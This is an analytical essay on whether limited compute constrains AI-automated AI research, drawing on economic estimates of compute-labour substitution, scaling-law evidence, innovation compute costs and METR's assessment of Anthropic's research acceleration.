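σ may also have changed since 2014, when AI research was a much smaller industry. Whitfill and Wu accept this too. If σ started above 1 and fell as labour grew, AI progress might accelerate for a while and then fizzle out. Like the manufacturing estimates, theirs also leave out any effect of cleverer or faster workers.

Whitfill and Wu agreed with a further objection, that their first version had left out software that makes experiments cheaper. If training algorithms became ten times as efficient between the two years of the invented example, the company would have 1,000 times as much effective compute per researcher, and the price of that compute relative to wages would have fallen to a hundredth of its earlier level. σ would then be 1.5 instead of 2. The correction brings the first estimate closer to 1 but not below it. It doesn't change the second estimate, because better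 algorithms also make the largest training runs more efficient.

In that early version, they said they would choose the near-frontier estimate if they had to pick one. They reasoned that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change σ so much. They admitted that this argument is far from conclusive, since both estimates could be wrong. They concluded that compute could seriously limit an intelligence explosion, but said the study had not hugely changed their views.

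### What the years since AlexNet suggest

A commenter on Davidson's note for Forethought raised a simpler objection to a low σ, which needs no wage data. The commenter estimates that compute for AI experiments has varied by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, when the image-recognition model AlexNet set off the current period of AI research, while human labour has varied by three or four. The commenter argues that if the two were strong complements, one of them should have become almost worthless at some point.

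Suppose that compute and labour matter equally today (α = 0.5), and that the field had 100 million times less compute and 1,000 times less labour in 2012. The production formula then gives the effect of adding 1% more labour in 2012:

| ρ | σ | Rise in the pace of research in 2012 from 1% more labour |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 0.01% |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 0.09% |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 0.24% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50% |

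If ρ is −0.4 and researchers and compute are balanced today, hiring more researchers in 2012 would have been pointless. If they were balanced in 2012, more compute would be almost useless today, yet companies spend billions of dollars on it. The commenter thinks it would be an astonishing coincidence if the two had only just come into balance.

Cheaper compute would have led companies to buy more of it per researcher even if σ were low, but the price fell too little to explain the shift. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, put the doubling time of computing speed per dollar at roughly two years, which implies a gain of about 90-fold over 13 years. With a σ of 0.7, compute would have to become more than 10 million times cheaper relative to wages to raise compute per researcher 100,000-fold. If wages stayed constant, a 90-fold change would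 need a σ of about 2.6, or 2.0 if labour grew 10,000-fold. This is close to Whitfill and Wu's first estimate, as expected, because both calculations compare the growth of raw compute with its price.

The objection therefore has the same weakness as that estimate. Davidson found it compelling against the simple formula and said it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2. But he thinks it is weaker if research depends on near-frontier experiments, because the number of such experiments hasn't grown by many orders of magnitude. He guesses that effective labour has grown perhaps tenfold over a decade, after allowing for less able recruits and duplicated work. With ρ = −0.4, if labour grew tenfold from balance, a further 1% increase in labour would still raise research output by 0.28%.

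Davidson nevertheless doubts that near-frontier experiments are essential. He argues in his note that over the past ten years, training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down.

### A labour elasticity of 0.8

Douglas and Verstyuk assume a Cobb–Douglas production function, which sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers and compute to 1 before any data enter the calculation. Their result therefore can't show how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of 0.8 they give for labour is an output elasticity (1 − α in the production formula, with α = 0.2), not an elasticity of substitution.

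They took the 0.8 from 2017 US statistics on labour's share of the value added in scientific research and development services, so they didn't measure it in AI research either. These statistics cover research of every kind, most of which uses far less compute than training a language model.

Douglas and Verstyuk then tested the formula on five decades of AI progress. The number of AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while computing resources doubled about every two years. An α of 0.2 accounts for this five-to-one difference in growth rates if labour's contribution is ignored. The full formula fits papers and patents well, but scores on machine-learning benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years, faster than it predicts. They suggest this is because AI research used a growing share of the world's computing, whereas they had assumed a constant share in their data.

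Spending at AI companies suggests a much higher α. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute takes 59% to 75% of research spending, and they use 0.67 for α, the output elasticity of compute. With σ = 1 and fixed compute, a thousand times the labour makes research ten times as fast if α is 0.67 and about 250 times as fast if α is 0.2.

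The difference also affects whether an acceleration could sustain itself. Ho and Whitfill use growth rates at OpenAI since late 2022 to calculate the return to research, which must exceed 1 for an explosion. With compute fixed, their figures give a return of about 0.3 if α is 0.67 and about 0.9 if α is 0.2. The spending estimate is the better guide for today's AI companies because it describes their own budgets, although it assumes that they divide their money efficiently.

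### What a randomised trial would measure

All these estimates come from organisations that chose their own mix of people and chips. Comparing researchers within one company wouldn't solve the problem, because managers tend to give more compute to projects they consider promising. Ho and Whitfill propose allocating compute budgets to researchers at random and measuring how much the researchers improve AI software. In their earlier paper, Whitfill and Wu also said they planned randomised trials to estimate σ.

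Such a trial could simulate abundant labour without hiring anyone. A researcher with a hundredth of the usual compute has 100 times as much labour per GPU-hour, the same ratio as a company with 100 times as many researchers on its existing cluster. With α = 0.5, cutting compute to a tenth would reduce the pace of research to 24% of normal if ρ is −0.4 and to 32% if it is 0, which would be hard to tell apart. With a thousandth of the compute, the pace would fall to 0.5% or 3.2%, more than a sixfold difference. Small cuts would mainly show how important compute is now (α), and larger ones would show how easily researchers can replace it (σ).

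No one appears to have published a trial like this. The best-known randomised trials of AI and productivity varied something else. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 programming tasks. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) comes closer. It describes an experiment in which 300 professional translators worked with language models trained with different amounts of compute. But the experiment tested how useful larger models are to translators, whose work does not involve running experiments.

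AI agents would be convenient to test because an experimenter can start many copies from the same point and give each a different GPU budget. METR got a hint of the possible results when it moved its speedrun agents from eight GPUs to 32, although it was comparing earlier trials with later ones. Results for agents might not apply to people, who may be better or worse at working with less compute.

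People in a short trial would also have little time to develop new ways of working, so the trial might underestimate how well labour can replace compute in the long run. An improvement found on a small compute budget may not work in a large model. Ho and Whitfill suggest separate experiments to test this, but point out that the final check would take enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

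## Can AI researchers learn more from the same GPUs?

Researchers with too few GPU-hours can make each run faster, use smaller runs, stop failing runs early, choose better ideas, or switch to work that involves little training. Agents could help with all of these. Whether a fixed cluster limits researchers to a fixed number of findings depends on how much each of these methods saves.

### Faster training code

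The simplest way to learn more from the same GPUs is to run the same experiment in less time. In Anthropic's training-code exercise, Claude's average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. *The Research Loop*, a short commentary on the result, calls the exercise a miniature research loop because Claude can rewrite the code, time it and try again. But Anthropic chose the goal and how to check it, so the exercise mainly measures engineering. It doesn't show whether Claude could decide what to study or invent a training method that works better in a large model.

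Real training code also has much less room for improvement. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision most often used for training, and nanochat already reaches 4.6 × 10¹⁴. Perfect code would therefore run the same calculation only about 2.2 times as fast. A 52-fold speed-up without reducing the amount of arithmetic is possible only if the original program used less than 2% of the processor's capacity. Cunningham and colleagues similarly point out that if kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, are 50% efficient today, they can become at most twice as fast. Using less precise numbers can raise the maximum, but researchers must then check that the model still learns as well.

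Even a twofold gain would be valuable, because it both doubles throughput and halves latency. Agents can also look for such gains with little compute. If the new code is supposed to produce the same numbers as the old code, they can test it with a few training steps instead of training a whole model. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that nine had used negligible FLOP. Some of the nine still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, the tests of ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training over many GPUs, used machines with about as much combined speed as 50 H100s.

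### Small runs that stand in for large ones

Much larger savings are possible if a small model can show what would happen in a large one. Researchers do this with scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls as training compute grows. A common form is

loss = *E* + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

where *C* is training compute and *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. Researchers train several small models, estimate *a* and *b*, and extend the curve. For a current version of the Transformer, the design behind almost all language models, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate *b* at 0.093. With that value, a thousand times as much compute roughly halves the part of the loss that training can remove.

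Training the 1-billion-parameter model from earlier, plus versions half and a quarter of its size, takes about 110 GPU-hours, while one run of the 100-billion-parameter model takes 833,000. Extrapolating from small models to larger ones can work well. Forethought cites OpenAI's finding that it could predict certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

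However, OpenAI was predicting how one method would perform at a larger size. Choosing between two methods is harder, because the one that works better in a small model may work worse in a large one. Suppose a new method starts with 5% more removable loss than the old one, but has an exponent of 0.100 instead of 0.093. It overtakes the old method in runs about 1,000 times as large. If its exponent is really 0.097, it doesn't overtake until runs are about 200,000 times as large. A researcher would have to measure the exponents very precisely to know whether the new method was worth using.

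In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used scaling laws to recommend increasing model size faster than the amount of training data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. Other researchers later traced the error in the earlier recommendation partly to the 2020 study's use of small models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that by 2023 the Chinchilla recipe needed 3.7 times less compute for the same result, assuming developers had been following the 2020 one.

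### Fewer wasted runs

If most ideas fail, a laboratory can save a lot of compute by noticing the failures sooner. Suppose that one idea in 20 works, three others look promising until the end, and the remaining 16 are visibly failing after a tenth of the run. Stopping those 16 early reduces the compute needed per finding from 20 full runs to the equivalent of 5.6. If an agent with better research judgement could also tell in advance that 15 of the 16 weren't worth trying, the total would fall to 4.1.

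| | Runs started per finding | Runs finished | Compute used, in full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No savings | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Early stopping | 20 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Better choice of ideas | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 4 | 4.1 |

Early stopping alone reduces compute use 3.6-fold, and better choice of ideas alone reduces it fourfold. Together they reduce it only 4.9-fold, rather than the 14-fold that multiplying the two savings would give, because both save compute on the same hopeless ideas. To save more, the agent would have to recognise the three near misses before running them, which is harder, and it would still need one full run to confirm each finding.

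Forethought lists several other ways abundant labour could get more out of each run. Agents could look for bugs and design flaws before an experiment starts, watch it constantly, analyse the results in depth, and compare them with every earlier experiment. Nobody has measured these savings in frontier research. Agents with poor judgement can also save compute by stopping too early, but they learn little that way. In Prime Intellect's tests, the weaker models abandoned good ideas after one unlucky run, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open-ended questions gave up on reasonable approaches within hours.

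### Work that needs little training

Researchers can make some improvements without training a new model. They can change the instructions a model receives (prompting), or the software around it that lets it use tools, check its work and divide a task among several copies (scaffolding). They can also fine-tune an existing model, which usually takes far less compute than training one from scratch. Forethought cites an analysis in which individual techniques of this kind often improved performance on particular tasks as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a roughly hundredfold increase.

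Testing these techniques still uses inference compute, and the amount grows with the length of the tasks. Suppose a team tests a change in agent software on 1,000 tasks with a 100-billion-parameter model. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so the test takes at least 1.4 GPU-hours at 10,000 tokens per task and at least 140 GPU-hours at a million. Even 140 GPU-hours is far less than training the 100-billion-parameter model takes, but it is more than fully training the 1-billion-parameter model takes. GPUs usually work less efficiently when generating text than in training, so the test would actually use more GPU time than these estimates.

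Data selection is harder to test with little compute, because researchers usually have to train a model on the selected data to see whether it helped. A large comparison cited by Gundlach and colleagues reported a tenfold efficiency gain from one carefully filtered dataset, although most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Those comparisons used 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, or roughly 70 to 7,000 GPU-hours at the speed assumed here. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering the text for the main training run may be a one-time gain. They are more hopeful about data for later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning tasks, because agents could help design them.

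In his note for Forethought, Davidson argues that compute stops an acceleration only if it blocks all of these routes. If prompting and agent software need few GPU-hours, for instance, researchers can concentrate on them. But the routes that remain open must also allow enough progress to sustain the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with the parts of model development that are easiest to check. They point out that this could produce a "growth spurt" that ends when the other parts limit progress, much as in Amdahl's law.

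### How better algorithms pay for more experiments

A discovery that makes training more efficient also reduces the compute that later experiments need. If a given capability takes half as much compute to train, the same GPUs can run twice as many experiments at that level. This is Davidson's main reason for thinking that the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips doesn't.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate how large the effect could be with the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level of loss, which fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Nanochat's reported training time is 1.65 hours on eight GPUs. At that rate, 1,000 GPUs could train about 54,500 such models in 30 days, compared with 78 if each took 700 times as long. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the whole fall to better algorithms, but faster chips also shorten training time,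 so the gain on a fixed set of chips may have been smaller.

In the production formula, the feedback multiplies compute *K* by algorithmic efficiency *A*. With ρ = −0.4 and α = 0.5, the ceiling on the pace of research then rises in proportion to *A* instead of staying at 5.7x. If Chan and colleagues' estimate of β is right, ideas get harder to find at about the same rate, so the two effects nearly cancel. With unlimited labour, software that used to improve three- to fourfold a year could keep improving at almost 5.7 times that rate and end the year hundreds or even thousands of times better. Without the feedback, it would end the year only seven to nine times better. This rough calculation shows why the two sides care so much about whether efficiency really lets researchers run more useful experiments.

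### Do useful experiments have to be near the frontier?

GPT-2-level experiments now take little compute, but they may not be worth running, because AI companies want to improve their best models. When training becomes twice as efficient, companies usually train a better model with the same compute instead of the same model with half as much. If useful experiments have to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest runs, as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate of σ assumes, better algorithms don't let a company run more of them, and the calculation no longer depends on *A*.

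Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of a company's compute. He also argues that algorithmic progress did not slow over ten years in which near-frontier experiments became scarcer.

The second reply is weaker than it looks. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the world's total compute. At those rates, the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run would fall by about a fifth each year. But the leading companies have taken a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in two years, or about 4.1-fold a year, so it could have kept running roughly the same number of these experiments. The number of researchers also grew, and their added labour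 may have made up for some of the scarcity elsewhere.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an essay for Epoch AI, gives a different answer to Davidson. He argues that the experiments a leading company considers small have grown. A run on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small compared with training GPT-4, but would have been enormous a few years earlier. He thinks such runs are probably large enough to reveal most of the methods that work best at scale. This partly supports Davidson, since a company whose cluster stopped growing could still run them. It also means that the important question is how large an experiment has to be in absolute terms, and past innovations offer some evidence on that.

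### Which innovations depended on scale?

Josephson's essay is based on *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which he wrote with Sanderson, Foley and colleagues. They call an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally in small and large models, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only with more compute. They compare innovations by their *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. They estimated these gains from published results, then tested some of the methods on small versions of GPT-2.

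Three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of about 3.5x in a model with 165 million parameters. The compute-dependent methods tested made smaller models worse than the baseline, but larger models performed about as well with them as without them. The Transformer, classed as compute-dependent, gave an estimated gain of 20x to 50x, based on the literature. Josephson concludes that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain, and that a software intelligence explosion is therefore harder than it might seem.

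The 99% is hard to interpret because efficiency gains multiply. If compute-dependent methods gave a 350-fold gain and the others gave a 3.5-fold gain, the first gain would be 100 times the second, but the second would still supply 18% of the doublings in efficiency. The classification is also uncertain, because the team based part of it on which methods appeared only in the largest models, and developers may have had other reasons for using them there. In the team's own experiments, no compute-dependent method clearly beat the baseline.

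A more serious problem is that a method can work best at a large scale and still be easy to discover at a small one. Josephson writes that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. But Sanderson and colleagues define compute-dependence by the scale at which an innovation's benefits are greatest, and they say researchers may first identify it in small experiments. The Transformer is a good example. Their 20x figure comes from one translation task, where the base model needed 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the best rival needed 7.7 × 10¹⁹. At the GPU speed used earlier, a single H100 would train the base Transformer in about 2.3 hours.

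Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, fits Josephson's argument better. Its inventor tested it mainly on small models in 2019, when memory was rarely a problem, so its value wasn't obvious until models grew. Even here, someone who knew how much memory a larger model would use could have predicted the benefit without training one.

#### The growing advantage of the Transformer

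Gundlach and colleagues tested scale-dependence more directly. They started from an estimate that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the innovations responsible. First they changed one part of a small Transformer at a time, such as its optimiser or the way it represents word order, and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gave a 7.9x gain, compared with the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

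The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the compute typical of notable models in 2023 gives the Transformer a 352-fold advantage. Together with the Chinchilla recipe, this advantage accounts for 88% of the doublings in the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers can explain. An old invention can therefore make training look more efficient every year just because companies use it in larger models.

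This further weakens Davidson's second reply. If algorithmic progress didn't slow as near-frontier experiments became scarcer, part of the reason may be that growing compute kept increasing the Transformer's benefit. On a fixed cluster, that source of progress would stop. For runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms gave perhaps a 20x gain, less than the 32x they would expect from better hardware.

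Their results are also hard to reconcile with the 700-fold fall in training time since GPT-2, which was already a Transformer. The later changes they count come to about 50-fold by 2023, including Chinchilla and generous allowances for better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens. The rest would have to come from newer methods, improvements they missed or faster chips.

But the 352x figure is extrapolated from much smaller runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, their largest model would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, and they extend the trend to runs more than 100,000 times as large. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the result a lot. However, when they vary the gap between the exponents by 25%, the two scale-dependent innovations still account for most of the gain. They also acknowledge that better settings might have helped the LSTMs. They did not test different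 datasets, and the period they cover ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make scale-dependent innovations harder to discover as well as less useful. Their own experiments give only mixed support for this. With models of at most 29 million parameters, they could see that the Transformer was better and that its advantage was growing. But they already knew which design to test and had years of advice on how to train it. A researcher with a thousand untested designs would have a much harder time spotting the one with a slightly better exponent. The Chinchilla episode supports their conclusion better, because the small runs in that case were misleading.

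#### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett estimated the compute used to discover each of his 36 innovations by adding up the compute for every model trained in the original paper, where the paper gave enough detail. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, and about half would have been possible on hardware no faster than eight H100s. The experiments in the Transformer paper add up to 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would take about 28 hours on one H100 and cost roughly $80 in rent today. Gundlach and colleagues credit the switch to the Transformer with 72% of the gain they can explain.

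Barnett's count treats the Transformer and a minor adjustment as equal, so it doesn't show what share of progress was possible with little compute. It also leaves out failed experiments, which researchers rarely publish, and most of the later work that confirmed these methods in large models. If 20 teams tried a new design and one succeeded, the count covers only the successful team. Meta and DeepSeek may also have used innovations they didn't describe, and closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic may rely on methods that took much more compute to develop. On the other hand, researchers who had plenty of compute may have used more than they needed.

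Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, the compute used to develop each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% range of 1.9 to 3.4. Compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, so the experiments behind new methods became smaller relative to the models that used those methods. At these rates, the ratio of experiment compute to model compute would fall to about an eleventh of its initial value in five years. This is better evidence for Davidson's view than his argument about the world's supply of chips, because it suggests that researchers did learn from experiments that used less and less compute relative to frontier models.

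In absolute terms, though, the experiments kept growing, so a fixed cluster can run fewer of them. Barnett projects that if the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, again excluding those that need almost none. That would occupy 1,000 GPUs for 29 days. Barnett thinks experiments grew at least partly because researchers had more hardware. If so, researchers could return to smaller experiments when compute was scarce, unless the easy discoveries at small sizes are running out.

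### Research on a cluster that never grows

While compute was growing, researchers could look for methods at scales nobody had tried before, where some discoveries were easy. They would lose this advantage on fixed hardware. Partly for this reason, Forethought lowers its estimate of the return to software research from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2. The return is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates only if the return is above 1, so under the lower estimate an explosion is uncertain even before counting the time needed to train each new model.

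Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop improving capabilities past a point set by training compute. But they also suggest that researchers may have found so many methods that favour large models because they were looking for such methods. A company that expects ten times more compute has little reason to perfect methods for the compute it already has. If it expected no more chips, it would have its agents look for methods that work well in small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent.

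DeepSeek is a partial example of this adjustment. US export controls limited its access to the best chips, and it reported training DeepSeek-V3 with 2.8 million GPU-hours. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed about as well or slightly worse, took 30.8 million GPU-hours on better chips. Sanderson and colleagues note that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and the two companies also used different data. Josephson says DeepSeek's most important methods were compute-dependent. Its final training run would have kept 1,000 GPUs busy for almost four months, so DeepSeek was short of chips only by the standards of the largest companies.

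## Has a shortage of compute held back AI-driven research so far?

A shortage of compute has probably held back AI-driven research to some extent, but not enough to stop research at Anthropic from speeding up. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concludes that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's staff report that their own productivity rose around twelvefold. Scarce compute could explain the difference, because a researcher who codes twelve times faster still has to wait for experiments to run. But exaggerated self-reports or slow human decisions could also explain it, and Anthropic has withheld most of the evidence that might show which explanation is right.

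### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse data.

METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, and records of how much Anthropic's agents spent on inference. It also interviewed about 15 employees. The two Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring acceleration helped collect and analyse the data. In a few cases Anthropic refused to share information it considered too sensitive.

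In exchange for this access, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, added that the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. According to ETV Bharat, he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), thezvi writes that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the part of the report most directly relevant to compute.

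Readers therefore have METR's conclusions but little of the reasoning behind them. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and METR's team disagreed about some of it. Still, METR is an outside group with no stake in Anthropic's share price, which makes it a better source than the company's announcements.

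### Two years of progress in one

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many tests on one scale so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic made about as much progress in that year as in the previous two.

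The estimate depends partly on models the public hasn't seen. METR included three such models, which finished training between July and October 2026, and thezvi writes that the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

The choice of method matters more than the confidence interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1x to 2.9x. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4x. METR considers two explanations possible. Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly before October 2025 and then caught up, in which case the doubling exaggerates how much its research has sped up. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors', in which case the comparison makes Anthropic look slower than it is.

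The philosopher Toby Ord also gets 1.4x, but by different reasoning. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, reports his objection that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 20. If 6 of those 20 points came from the size of the Mythos run, the underlying rate would be 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one.

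If Ord is right, Anthropic sped up partly by using a lot of training compute at once. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Both could be partly right, because training compute can grow steadily on average but arrive in large steps. A step in the middle of a year makes that year's progress look faster. METR saw the training figures, which are not public. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the benchmark scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic didn't redact.

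Overall, METR judges that progress roughly doubled, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3x or 3x. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR doesn't know whether Anthropic's models are improving equally fast at less clearly defined work.

Anthropic has since accepted much of this. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. In August, the company reported an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2", but according to Rodriguez, METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in July may already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

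On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. In its documentation for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company wrote that this model probably hadn't met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, since the statement to investors is about where the company's research is heading and the documentation is about a single model. Anthropic evidently doesn't expect a shortage of compute to keep the acceleration below twofold. McCandlish had promised a report "in the coming weeks" with the company's own analysis of its pace.

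### Did Anthropic speed up by running more experiments?

METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic used more training compute every year, and its models improved partly for that reason, but METR claims that this growth didn't speed up enough to explain the faster progress.

That leaves experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, their company has a strong incentive to give them more compute, because every extra idea needs a test. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

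software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the amount of labour and the company doubles research compute to match, progress also doubles. The extra labour multiplies it by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and the extra compute multiplies it by 2^0.45, or 1.37. Labour therefore accounts for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%. If we apply that split to METR's 80%, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration and compute for 36%. Tadepalli agrees that Anthropic sped up. He tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

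His split assumes that Anthropic could get more compute for its researchers without paying ever higher prices. If it had to take chips from customers, it would have added fewer chips for research, and AI's share of the credit would be larger. By the post's calculation, that share would reach 80% only if the cost of an additional unit of compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary. That is possible for a company that earns almost $7 in revenue for every dollar it spends on serving customers.

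Anthropic's accounts provide a rough check. Research, training and internal use rose from 52% of its compute spending in the first half of 2025 to 66% a year later, so this spending was 27% higher than it would have been at a constant share. In Greenblatt's formula, 27% more compute raises the pace by 11%, which is about 15% of the way to a doubling (on the same multiplicative scale). Compute may have contributed more than this if AI also helped Anthropic earn the revenue to increase its total compute spending faster, or less if the extra money went to final training runs or to running the agents.

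METR also saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the following 12 months. It is not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The published summary of what METR examined includes training compute and spending on agents, but has no separate entry for experiment compute.

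The forecast is about a company that keeps adding chips, so even if it is right, it is weak evidence of what would happen if Anthropic's supply of compute stopped growing. Anthropic may avoid a bottleneck because it can run more experiments as its agents propose more of them. According to Barlark, Tadepalli reads METR's statement the same way.

One employee METR interviewed said that people can now "spam 10 ideas at Claude" and see which ones work. Trying ten ideas instead of one takes ten times as much experiment compute, unless the tests are smaller than before. Another employee, in a passage Barlark quotes from Tadepalli's post, felt "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code." So compute limits at least some of Anthropic's researchers, even though their work has sped up.

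### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

The twelvefold productivity gain comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was double the figure staff had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

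Suppose that these reports are accurate and apply to everyone, and that research compute stayed at the level it would have reached without AI. The production formula then gives these results, where α is the weight of compute and ρ determines how easily labour replaces it:

| α | ρ | Pace with 6 times the labour | Pace with 12 times | Labour needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (Greenblatt's formula) | 0 | 2.7x | 3.9x | 3.5x |
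| 0.5 | 0 | 2.4x | 3.5x | 4.0x |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | 2.1x | 2.6x | 5.2x |
| 0.67 | 0 | 1.8x | 2.3x | 8.2x |
| 0.67 | −0.4 | 1.6x | 1.8x | 27x |

If α is 0.67, the value Ho and Whitfill took from company budgets, twelve times the labour would make research about twice as fast, which is the speedup METR found. A compute limit could therefore explain the whole gap. Under Greenblatt's formula, a compute limit could explain only part of the gap, because twelve times the labour should still have made research almost four times as fast.

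But this explanation holds only if compute grew less than labour. If Anthropic doubled its research compute to match a doubling of labour, as in Tadepalli's example, progress would be twice as fast with only twice the labour. The twelvefold figure would then be wrong or mean something else. A shortage of compute can explain less of why the acceleration wasn't larger if more of that acceleration came from extra compute.

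Timing accounts for some of the gap. The twelvefold figure is for people using the latest internal model, while METR's 1.9x is an average since October 2025. The models METR tested came from earlier research, done when employees reported a sixfold gain or less. With a sixfold gain, every row of the table is between 1.6x and 2.7x, which is within METR's range.

#### Can people judge how much AI helps them?

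METR itself finds the self-reports hard to interpret. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) wrote that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions, and cited its own research showing that such answers are badly calibrated. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had cut the time they needed by about 20%, but the tools had increased it by 19%. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may not have become better at judging how much time they save.

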